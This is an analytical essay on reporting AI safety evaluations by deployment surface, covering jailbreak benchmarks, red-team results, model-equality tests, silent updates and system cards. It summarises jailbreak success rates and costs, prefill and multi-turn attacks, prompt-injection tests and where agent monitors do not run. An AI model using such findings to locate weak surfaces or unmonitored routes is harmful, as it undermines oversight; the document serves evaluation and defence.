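Buyers need a way to compare products, and a hospital choosing between ten chatbots can't easily compare them using ten tables of different tests. In insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), Peter Mattson, president of the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, says that companies are putting AI into their products but have "no standardized way of evaluating product safety". Mattson wanted a grade that "a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with", according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists standards bodies and governments among the users of the organisation's benchmarks, which have covered 109 models.

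A simple comparison also puts pressure on developers. FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for them below an estimated $14,000. That gap is easy to understand, and harder for a company to explain away than a weak result deep in a system card.

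A company with forty published results can advertise only the best ones, but it can't do that with one score whose weights someone fixed in advance. Separate results also have larger margins of error than a pooled score. On the API, Opus 5 handled 69% of self-harm conversations appropriately and Mythos 5 handled 54%, but Anthropic's margins are 9 and 14 points, so there may be no real difference. Someone who compares two equally safe models on 20 separate results should expect about one "significant" difference by chance. Readers who get only a table will also combine the rows in their heads, usually without knowing how much traffic each surface has.

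These are good reasons to put a score at the top of a report, but the report should still list the separate results below it, because a buyer who will use only the API needs the API result. The provider should also publish the weight given to each result, so that readers can substitute their own, and put the result for the weakest public surface next to the average.

### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

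*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) grades each model on how well it resists jailbreaks. The researchers tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories. They sent each request unchanged and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that they call the resilience gap.

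The grade depends on how a model's rate of unsafe responses compares with that of a reference model, which is the second-best of the smaller models when not under attack.

| Grade | Rate of unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference model's rate |
| Good | More than 0.5 but less than 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference rate |
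| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

Relative grades make models easy to compare, but a model's grade can change even if the model stays the same. A model with 8% unsafe responses is Good if the reference model has 10%, but only Fair if a later edition uses a safer reference model with 5%. The bands are also wide. With a reference rate of 10%, rates of 6% and 14% would both be Good. Excellent is the only absolute grade, and the sample is too small to establish it for plain requests. One unsafe response in 264 is already 0.38%, and a model with none could still have a true rate of about 1%.

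The average resilience gap combines two groups of models with very different results. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues don't yet know whether these models recognised the jailbreaks, misunderstood the rewritten requests or gave answers that the automated grader misclassified.

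Grading errors are the benchmark's main weakness. In a comparison with human labels, the automated grader passed 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as unsafe. The human-labelled sample was probably harder to grade than the benchmark as a whole, because if the grader flagged safe responses that often everywhere, even perfectly safe models would appear unsafe 38% of the time, and the measured rate under attack was 19%. The sample's error rates therefore can't be used to correct the published results. Maple and colleagues argue that relative grades cancel some of the shared error, but acknowledge that the errors may differ between models.

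#### The access it leaves out

The benchmark's attacker can send only one text message, which excludes longer conversations, images, tools, prefill and changes to the weights. But all eight models are open-weight, so anyone who runs them can do most of these things. The omission matters a great deal for gpt-oss-120b. Its resilience gap was 3.3 points, while Struppek and colleagues got harmful answers to 90.5% of their requests by using their best prefill strategy and skipping the model's reasoning. The studies used different requests and graders, but that is unlikely to explain most of the difference in results. The grade can help a company that offers the model through a plain chat interface, but it is little help in judging what someone who downloads the model can do.

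Conversation length also affects results on hosted surfaces. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single-message attacks with attacks over several turns on 15 models. The success rate differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of them. It rose from 18.10% to 73.35% over several turns for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by nearly 35 points for Amazon's Nova Lite. Cisco sells AI security products and so benefits from alarming results, but that would not explain why some models resisted attacks better in longer conversations.

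Maple and colleagues expect models with safety filters around them to resist more attacks than bare models. If they are right, a bare model's grade will understate the safety of some hosted products and overstate the safety of some downloads. Readers need to know which surface the grade came from to tell which error is likely.

### Whether safety is a property of a model

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to more than the averaging. In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology), they argue that most questions about misuse have no answer until someone specifies how and where people will use the model.

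Phishing is Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example. A phishing email can look like an ordinary message about a deadline, with a link. The harmful content is on the linked page, which the model has no access to. To guarantee that it never wrote a phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write any emails. Attackers can do the same with many other tasks by leaving out whatever would reveal their purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, for example in email scanners. They also see an advantage in monitoring accounts, because hundreds of requests reveal more about a user's intentions than one does.

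This argument partly supports separate reporting, because filters, monitoring and vetting belong to a deployment surface and not to the model's weights. It also implies limits to what separate reporting can achieve. A tester would probably count a polite email with a link as harmless on every surface, but whether the recipient loses money depends on email scanners and banks, which a system card doesn't test.

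In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some protections belong in the model and others around it, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. A reader commenting on the essay at AI as Normal Technology points out that regulations require planes and drugs to be safe in ordinary and even slightly careless use, apart from any concern about malicious use.

Results from models tested in the same way support this reply. Anthropic gave its models 112 harmful tasks to carry out on a computer, with the same tools and no extra safeguards. Opus 5 refused 93.75% and Opus 4.8 refused 81.70%. Opus 5 improved most on tasks such as compiling information about private individuals and producing fraudulent documents, where the request itself suggests the harm.

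Narayanan and Kapoor allow for some cases like this. They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material, and they don't consider red teaming useless. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how many harmful requests resemble the phishing email. Their biology example looks weaker than it did in 2024. They wrote that information about making pathogens was readily available and that the laboratory work was the hard part. As a precaution, Anthropic now treats Opus 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons.

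A model's result is therefore meaningful when the request reveals the harm, as long as the report also names the surface. For requests like the phishing email, neither a model-level nor a surface-level score measures the risk.

### A report table

A useful table gives each test's conditions next to its result. It also needs a status column, because an empty cell can mean several things, as the unexplained blanks in xAI's Grok 4 card showed. "Measured" means someone tested this surface and snapshot. "Inferred" means the result comes from another surface, configuration or snapshot. "Untested" means the surface exists but has no result, and "not applicable" means the provider does not offer the surface.

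According to Anthropic, people can reach Claude Opus 5 through claude.ai, Claude Code, Anthropic's API and the platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The table below covers these routes and a few others, with one example test for each measured surface. The July dates are those of the system card.

| Surface | User's controls | Filters active | Snapshot and date | Test | Attempts | Result and interval | Over-refusal | Tester | Status |
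|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Own turns | None | Final, July 2026 | Single harmful requests | Not given | 98.54% ± 0.14 harmless | 0.47% ± 0.08 | Anthropic | Measured |
| API, no system prompt | System prompt, all turns | None | Final, July 2026 | Single harmful requests | Not given | 96.34% ± 0.16 harmless | 0.09% ± 0.02 | Anthropic | Measured |
| A developer's chatbot on the API | Own turns | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Untested |
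| API with cyber filters | System prompt, all turns | Cyber filters | Earlier snapshot, no date | Attacks on harmful cyber tasks | About 100 hours | One task completed; no interval | Not given for this test | Trajectory Labs | Inferred |
| Claude Code | Own turns, files, tools | None | Final, July 2026 | Malicious coding requests | 61 requests, 10 times each | 89.00% refused; no interval | 0.18% | Anthropic | Measured |
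| Claude Cowork, using a browser | Own turns | Auto mode | Final, July 2026 | Prompt injection | 129 scenarios, 10 times each | No attack succeeded; no interval | Not given | Anthropic | Measured |
| Vetted cyber access | As API | Some cyber filters lifted | Final, July 2026 | Building Firefox exploits, all filters off | 250 | 52.4% succeeded; no interval | Not applicable | Anthropic | Inferred |
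| Amazon, Google, Microsoft | As API | Not given | Not given | Same as API | Not given | Taken from API | Taken from API | Anthropic | Inferred |
| Prefill, fine-tuning, open weights | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Not applicable |

The largest gap is in the top two rows, which a full report would repeat with the production filters on.

The number of attempts is also missing there. If Anthropic's margins are ordinary 95% intervals, they imply roughly 28,000 graded answers for the app and 53,000 for the API. Readers shouldn't have to work this out. They also can't tell how many different requests those answers came from, and sending one request a hundred times gives much weaker evidence than sending a hundred different requests once each.

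The margin of error on the 89% refusal rate in the Claude Code row depends on how consistently the model responds to the same request. Anthropic ran 61 malicious requests ten times each. If all 610 answers were independent, the margin would be about 2.5 points. If the model always treated the same request in the same way, the test would effectively have only 61 results, and the margin would be about 8 points. The true margin is probably between the two, and Anthropic could calculate it from its records.

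The perfect result for Claude Cowork needs an interval too. With no failures in 129 scenarios, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. The result also needs an over-refusal rate, to show that auto mode did not block everything.

For the cyber filters, the table gives the worst result from an outside tester. Two other companies, 10a Labs and Gray Swan, completed none of the tasks. Each tester should have a separate row, because a combined "outside testing" row could show that most testers failed and omit the one that succeeded. Anthropic expects these results to hold for the final model because its safeguards generally work equally well across snapshots. That is reasonable, but the status stays "inferred" until someone repeats the test on the final model.

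The developer's chatbot is untested because Anthropic ran its harmful-request tests only without a system prompt and with Anthropic's own system prompt. Results from a sample of customers' system prompts could fill this row.

### Whether the table helps attackers

A table of safety results for each surface shows attackers which one is weakest. Without it, they would have to test each surface themselves, and some would give up or get caught. The provider can't take the information back once it is public. If the weak surface is an open-weight model, the developer can't fix the copies that people already have.

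How much publishing a weakness helps an attacker depends on how hard it is to find. In FAR.AI's tests, an attacker needed $24 to break Grok 4.5 in its weakest domain. Publishing that result saves an attacker little, but it tells customers something important that they would never have tested themselves. For Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, $14,000 might not be enough, so a hint about where to look could help an attacker a great deal. The objection is therefore strongest for well-protected models and the most dangerous subjects, and weak for most of the rows above.

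Much of the remaining risk comes from the details of an attack, and a provider can publish the attack's success rate without them. MLCommons publishes each model's grade and resilience gap, along with average results for broad types of attack. It withholds the specific attacks, the rewritten requests, the code and the prompts for its automated grader. Withholding these also protects the benchmark, because developers could otherwise train their models on it.

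MLCommons did not name the models it tested for its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, but it named all eight models it tested for version 1.0, after giving their developers 14 days' notice. It still doesn't publish each model's results by category of harm. Maple and colleagues expect to keep withholding each model's results for weapons of mass harm, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and depend on specialist knowledge. They plan to publish each model's results for child sexual exploitation once they can give reliable margins of error, because experts told them the results would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

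A provider can reasonably withhold attack wording, templates, code and the exact thresholds of its filters. For the most dangerous subjects, it could replace an exact rate with a range. It could also delay publishing a weakness in a hosted model until it has a fix, as long as it sets a deadline. It should still list every surface, its protections, who tested it and how often it refuses acceptable requests, since nobody could learn from this how to carry out an attack.

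The report should give results that the provider holds back a fifth status, "withheld", and state the reason and the name of an outside body that has seen the full figures. Otherwise readers can't tell a dangerous result from a test that nobody ran. MLCommons keeps its complete records for authorised auditors, and one of its member organisations has reviewed the attacks.

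## Checking that the results describe the system being served

A correctly reported result can still describe a system that nobody uses. After the test, the provider may point the model's name to a newer version, rewrite the system prompt or replace a safety filter. Another company that hosts the model may run it with different settings. The report's snapshot column shows which version the testers used, but readers also need to know whether users still get that version with the same protections.

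### Names that move and names that stay fixed

Some model names are aliases, which the provider can redirect to a new version at any time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces one alias, "deepseek-chat", through DeepSeek's release notes. Developers could keep using that name while DeepSeek changed the model behind it across ten documented releases in nineteen months. An alias can also select different models on different platforms at the same time. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, "opus" selects Opus 5.5 on Google Cloud but Opus 4.6 on Microsoft's platform.

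A snapshot identifier is safer than an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a name such as claude-opus-5 never change, even though the name has no date and looks like an alias. But Anthropic can change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic under the same identifier, and says this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour.

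Some changes to the surrounding system are large enough to make earlier results out of date. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that the cyber classifier it added before Claude Fable 5 returned on 1 July flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Any over-refusal rate measured at launch with the filters on therefore stopped being accurate within a month.

A product can also change while the API stays the same. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three changes to Claude Code that left the weights and the API alone. One lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Another added a system prompt instruction to be less wordy, which hurt code quality, and Anthropic removed it after four days. Anthropic says its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and someone testing only the API would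 have missed these changes. The complaints were about quality, not safety, but system prompts and reasoning settings affect refusals too.

A deployed system sometimes changes in ways the provider didn't intend. InfoQ (2025) reported that three infrastructure bugs, including a routing error, made Claude's answers worse in 2025, with different symptoms on different platforms.

### The same model on different hosts

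Companies that host open-weight models can save money by quantizing them, which means rounding each weight to fewer bits. A model with 100 billion weights takes 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits, but the rounding can change its answers. A host could also secretly serve a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies how to audit for this substitution.

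*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to detect, from text alone, whether a host is serving a changed version of a model. The tester sends the same prompts, about ten times each, to the host and to a trusted copy of the weights, then compares the answers character by character. If answers from the same source are more alike than answers from different sources, by more than chance would explain, the tester concludes that the two systems differ. In simulations with 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantization.

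"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests of 31 endpoints (addresses that developers call) serving four Llama models in summer 2024. Answers from 11 of them differed from those produced by the weights Meta had released, some by as much as a different model's would. Each check cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, a co-author, also co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test, though none of the hosts saw the results before publication. The results are old, and the test doesn't measure whether the differing answers are more harmful.

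The LessWrong post *The name is not the model* reports sending 100 harmful requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro through Google's own API and through OpenRouter, at the same time and with the same system prompt. Eleven models graded the answers. By their median, 12% of the requests got harmful answers through Google's API and 57% through OpenRouter. Both routes refused nearly all of the 14 most severe requests, so almost all of the gap came from subjects such as fraud, hacking and misinformation. Turning off Google's adjustable safety filters made almost no difference.

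The result also changed over time. On a stricter measure, the compliance rate through OpenRouter fell from 57% to 19% in twelve days while the dated model identifier stayed the same. This was one person's study of one model, with an unusual system prompt that told the model to be as helpful as possible, so it shows that a large gap can occur but not how often.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, reports four limited probes of deployed systems. The first compared endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, the second compared languages within a single deployment, and the third repeated requests over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. The fourth examined safe redirection, where a model steers the user away from harm without refusing, which a count of refusals would not include. Behaviour varied with the type of response,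 the endpoint, the language and the date.

According to the paper, outsiders can't be sure what causes such variation. Two DeepSeek endpoints might differ in their numerical precision, system prompt or moderation, or one host might have updated its copy of the model. A tester can report that one endpoint gave more harmful answers, but not that its weights are less safe.

Some differences between hosts are unrelated to safety policy but can still distort a safety test. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing business uses of AI, lists limits that hosts impose on answer length, images and tool calls. It found no documented case of a benchmark counting such a limit as a model failure. In a safety test, though, a host that cuts off an answer before the harmful part could make the model look safer than it is.

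### What outsiders can verify

Abraham and Bucknall call a change a "silent update" if it materially affects users and no public notice links it to a named version and date. The change can be in the model layer (the weights), the system layer (prompts, filters, routing and tools) or the surface layer (differences between an app and an API, or a switch between models during a conversation). A new filter can therefore be a silent update even if the weights stay the same.

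Researchers scored nine API providers on 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs, retirement policies and safety tests. They also scored seven hosts on four questions. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score. The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Cohere scored 22, but this was a slightly larger share of its possible total than OpenAI's score because two questions about chatbots did not apply to Cohere.

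| What the provider offers | Providers |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A documented snapshot that customers can keep using | 5 of 9 |
| A full map from aliases to snapshots | 2 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes marked in the change log | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names a snapshot customers can call | 1 of 9 |
| The snapshot currently behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |
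| A way to link an API response to the evaluation of that version | 0 of 9 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers can call a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card does not specify which snapshot produced the results, so readers cannot tell from the card whether they describe the model that developers are using.

The zero in the last row depends on a strict standard. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which has a fixed identifier. A reader who trusts Anthropic can match most of the card's results to the API, though some dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots. Abraham and Bucknall score this as a failure because outsiders can't verify that the weights, system prompt and filters are the ones Anthropic tested. That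 standard is fair for a regulator, but a named snapshot is still a big improvement for an ordinary customer because it prevents accidental confusion about versions.

Some hosts already provide better ways to link test results to the system being served. Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from the deployment's files that changes if the files change. Users still have to trust Replicate to run those files. Together AI is the only one of the seven hosts that publishes the numerical precision of the models it serves.

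The ICML paper reviewed 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts), and none met its full standard either. Both studies measure what companies disclose, so a low score doesn't show that a company changes its models often or makes them less safe.

### When a change should lead to a new test

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty:

- **Capability trigger.** If a change shifts benchmark scores beyond a set amount, significantly alters refusals on a fixed safety test or adds a dangerous capability, the provider repeats the full evaluation.
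- **Drift trigger.** If answers to a large fixed set of prompts move beyond a threshold, the provider updates its documentation.
- **Component trigger.** If the provider changes a system prompt, filter, router, tool or similar part, it records the change publicly within a fixed period.

They leave the exact thresholds open. They also warn that companies may tune their models to the reference prompts. Rotating the prompts or keeping some private would make this harder.

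The component trigger seems too weak by itself. Replacing a filter would require only a log entry unless refusals changed significantly, and the provider can't know whether they did without running the safety test. The provider should therefore run at least a short test on the affected surfaces after every component change. A new app prompt affects only the app, a new filter affects the surfaces that use it, and new weights affect every surface.

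*SURE* (Han, Jung and Lee) proposes a format for this short test. The provider runs the same fixed requests before and after the update and compares the results request by request, because an update can raise the total score while bringing back failures that an earlier version had fixed. Based on the comparison, the provider releases the update, blocks it or escalates it for review. Testing the old version more thoroughly can't replace this test, since *Hair-Trigger Alignment* shows, by proof and experiment, that tests of a model's visible responses can't reliably determine whether it will stay aligned after an update.

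### How to check a published report

A reader with API access can check much of this without the provider's help:

1. **Find the exact identifier and test date.** If the report gives only a family name such as "GPT-5", ask the provider which snapshot it tested. Without an answer, the results can't be tied to a version.
2. **Confirm that the identifier still works.** Call it on each host and save the version name that comes back. Retirement dates differ. Cohere withdrew one version of Command R from its own API in September 2025, but Amazon kept serving it until August 2026.
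3. **Read the change logs since the test date.** Look for new system prompts, filters, fallback models and default settings.
4. **Repeat a small sample on each surface.** Use the same harmful and acceptable requests, settings and grader everywhere, and run the surfaces at the same time. Save the full answers and note any that the host cut short.
5. **Repeat the sample on a schedule.** If the result changes, confirm it with a second run before asking the provider about the cause.

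None of the seven providers with chatbots discloses which snapshot its chatbot runs on, so the second step is impossible for a consumer app, and the reader can only compare behaviour.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) suggests a useful way to label each result. It defines a hosted model by its version, provider, protocol, context limit, price, speed, reliability and time of measurement. A safety tester can leave out price and speed, but should add the system prompt and filters as far as they are known.

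Cheap monitoring can help testers decide when to repeat the sample. Some APIs return the probability the model gave to each token, and a shift in these probabilities suggests something has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 endpoints for more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two hosts declined to share details, and one of them said it makes changes regularly. The estimated cost was $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. But changing a filter that acts only on harmful requests will not affect answers to harmless prompts, so testers still need to send some harmful ones.

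### How many requests the check needs

A model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. In the Gemini experiment, the model served through OpenRouter complied with 57 of the 100 requests in each of two runs three days apart, but the results for 36 requests changed between runs, 18 in each direction. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single answer agreed with the result of repeated sampling 92.4% of the time, and recommends collecting at least three answers per request.

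*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* (2026) treats each answer as an independent trial with some chance of failure. Under that assumption, a standard formula gives the number of answers n needed in each of two runs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the rates of harmful answers before and after the change. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change from p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>2</sub>. For a rise from 3% to 6%, n is 7.84 × 0.0855 / 0.0009, or about 745.

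| Harmful answers, before → after | Answers needed in each run |
|---|---|
| 1% → 2% | about 2,300 |
| 3% → 6% | about 745 |
| 5% → 10% | about 430 |
| 10% → 20% | about 200 |

A tester could get 750 answers by sending 250 requests three times each. If both runs use the same requests, the formula is conservative, because many requests get the same result every time. The conclusion then applies only to those 250 requests, and a change in how the model handles other subjects could go unnoticed. A gap as large as the one between the two Gemini routes would be obvious with 30 answers from each.

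Checking several surfaces raises the chance of a false alarm. With four surfaces and a 5% risk on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% (1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>). Allowing a risk of only 1.25% on each surface keeps the total near 5%. This changes 1.96 to 2.50 in the formula, which increases the number of answers needed to detect a rise from 3% to 6% to about 1,060.

Readers should usually compare later results with their own first run rather than with the published figure. Providers seldom publish all their requests and grading rules, so a reader who measures a rate of 6% where the system card lists 3% may have used harder requests. If the reader's rate has doubled a month later, with the same requests and the same grader, the system has probably changed.

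### Why providers change systems quickly and hide some details

Requiring a full evaluation before every safeguard change would leave people exposed to known jailbreaks for longer. The provider could instead announce the change immediately and publish a short test by a fixed deadline. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, Anthropic plans to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms how severe they are. It blocked the Fable 5 jailbreak, which Amazon researchers had found, and restored the model less than three weeks after suspending it. The US agency CAISI had already tested both the old and new safeguards when Anthropic announced the model's return, which suggests that outside testing doesn't have to take long.

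The case for hiding a safeguard altogether is weaker. At launch, Fable 5 had a hidden safeguard that made its answers worse when it detected work on developing frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's reasons for hiding it. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time. It said a hidden one could have a narrower target and be released quickly with very few false positives. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguard visible.

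A hidden safeguard like this can invalidate an evaluation. Someone testing Fable 5's skill at AI research might have mistaken the weakened answers for the model's real ability. Random sampling would hardly help, because the safeguard affected only 0.03% of traffic, and a tester would need about 10,000 ordinary requests for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that companies could use the same methods to favour a government or a business. It proposes that they pledge not to use undisclosed interventions of this kind, and publish a "system spec" that covers the whole deployed system as well as the model.

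A provider can keep a filter's exact thresholds private and still publish the date of each change and its effect on the rates of harmful answers and over-refusal.

Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist fixed triggers because of the cost, the exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. Contracts could also discourage the checks described above, because six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broad bans on competing uses. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest, possibly on condition that testers publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider. Providers could write the same exception into their terms without waiting for a law.

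## What published system cards and rules ask for

Readers can check a system only if its developer has published what it tested and under which conditions. Anthropic and xAI report some results separately for the app and the API. Other large developers mostly divide their results by model or type of risk, which most of their commitments allow.

### OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

For harmful requests and jailbreaks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mainly gives one result per model. OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone, without the classifiers and monitors that it uses in production. Some of its other tests used different configurations:

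| Test | Configuration | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreaks refused | Model alone | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Severe biology requests handled safely | Model alone | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Harmless biology requests not refused | Model alone | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Harmful biology requests refused (SecureBio's test) | Safeguards on | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless biology requests allowed (SecureBio's test) | Safeguards on | 99% | 95.3% |
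| Unintended outcomes in office tasks | Without → with confirmation policy | 18.8% → 8.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| Proof-of-concept exploits completed | Standard → vetted access | 5% → 90% | 2.4% → 92% |

The biology rows don't show the effect of Astra's safeguards, because the two tests used different requests and scoring rules. OpenAI found that Astra handled 99.8% of severe requests safely without safeguards, while SecureBio found that it refused 82.9% of harmful requests with them on. SecureBio counted only blocks and answers that avoided the question, whereas OpenAI also gives credit for safe answers. To measure what the safeguards added, SecureBio would have to send its own requests to the model without them.

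In the same rows, the rate of wrongly refused biology requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2% for the model alone and from 1% to 4.7% with safeguards on. OpenAI's overview nevertheless describes Astra as better both at handling harmful requests and at avoiding needless refusals. OpenAI mentions a "slight regression" in the detailed section, but a biologist who read only the overview would wrongly expect fewer needless refusals.

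The confirmation policy, which users get by default, is a set of instructions for when an agent should stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. It more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes but made little difference to Astra's. OpenAI published the rates with and without the policy, which is useful because a developer who builds an agent without it needs the rate without it.

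Protection also differs between parts of the same API. OpenAI has added a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. In ChatGPT, Codex and most uses of the Responses API, one of OpenAI's two main developer interfaces, the monitor can pause or end a conversation. For Responses API requests that carry no lasting record of the conversation, it can only send an alert. It does not run on the other interface, Chat Completions, because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there. A single "API" row would merge these three levels. OpenAI describes them but doesn't give a detection rate for each, so customers can't tell how much protection they lose by choosing one interface over another.

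Developers can tighten access as well as loosen it. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary that the company can switch on for accounts that look risky. With this boundary on, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests it would normally allow. In biology it scored 97.7% for safe answers, but OpenAI gives no over-refusal rate with that score, so readers can't tell how often a wrongly flagged biologist would be refused legitimate help. An inventory therefore needs an entry for flagged accounts too.

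Vetted users can get far more help with some kinds of security request than others, so a single test can be misleading about what vetting gives a defender. In OpenAI's earlier test, a set of sensitive security requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2% with Daybreak Blue, and Astra completes 3.5%. But Daybreak Blue raises Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% for proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders often need to confirm that a flaw is real, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for authorised simulated attacks. The terms of vetted access may also have changed. In August OpenAI described Daybreak Blue as removing the system-level cyber filters, but it now says that vetted access keeps monitoring and some blocks.

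Four private red-teaming companies attacked Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI gave them a testing API that showed which stage had blocked a request, information a customer wouldn't have. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI judged jailbreaks first by how much prohibited material they unlocked and then by how much ability the model lost, so an attack that produced a single harmful answer might not have counted.

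The UK AI Security Institute noticed that the API often failed to return summaries of Astra's reasoning, with up to 80% missing in long simulated cyberattacks. A customer who planned to supervise an agent through those summaries would have few to read.

### A card for a voice product

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) comes closer to reporting on a deployment surface. GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini are voice models that can pass harder work to OpenAI's other models. OpenAI tested them with this delegation turned on, "matching the deployment context".

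Paying users get GPT-Live-1 by default and free users get the mini version, so the results also compare two groups of customers. On difficult requests taken from real use, GPT-Live-1 answered safely in 90% of mental health cases and 96% of self-harm cases, compared with 84% and 92% for the mini version. OpenAI picked requests that its earlier voice models had handled badly, so failures should be rarer in ordinary use. It gives no sample sizes, and part of the gap could be chance. Still, free users may get weaker protection on two subjects where a bad answer can do serious harm.

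In production, safeguards can interrupt an answer, play a spoken safety message or end the call. The red teamers worked without them, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether the safeguards were active in the scored tests. It also gives no over-refusal rate. For the requests from real use, OpenAI transcribed the audio before generating the answers, so it's unclear whether the models received audio or text.

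OpenAI also assumes that delegated work gets the safeguards of whichever model does it. But that model receives its task through GPT-Live, which could leave out a worrying detail from earlier in the call. Testers could check this by sending the same harmful requests to GPT-Live and, in writing, to the model behind it.

### Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards separately. It first assesses misuse risks in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and manipulation, then how much harmful use the safeguards catch and how well they resist attack. This is close to the distinction between a capability test and a full-system test.

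The report also has a section on Fairwind, Google's programme for vetted users. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google first gave the model to a select group of cyber defenders through this programme. "Guardrail-free" could mean that Google lifted only the cyber filters or all filters, which are different configurations to test.

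The main headings are types of risk, so a reader who wants to compare the Gemini app with the API has to search under each one. Google Cloud also lets customers set their own thresholds for content filters and offers further optional filters, so one result for the platform describes only one setting. Google could report results for the default setting and the loosest one, which by the inclusion rule is at least as exposed as the others if everything else is the same.

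Google's shorter model cards give less detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports automated safety results only as changes from the previous model, not as rates. A 10% fall in unsafe answers could mean a fall from 20% to 18% or from 1% to 0.9%, and the difference would matter a great deal to a buyer. The LessWrong experiment found a large gap between two routes to this same model, but the card gives no figure to compare with either result.

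Finding the right document also takes work. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* describes Google's case for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro as spread over a model card, a frontier safety report and a supplement on methods. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of these documents, has separate entries for its audio models, its robotics models and its open-weight Gemma models. Separate entries help when products use different weights, but the index does not distinguish between two ways of accessing the same weights.

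### Meta and the Chinese developers

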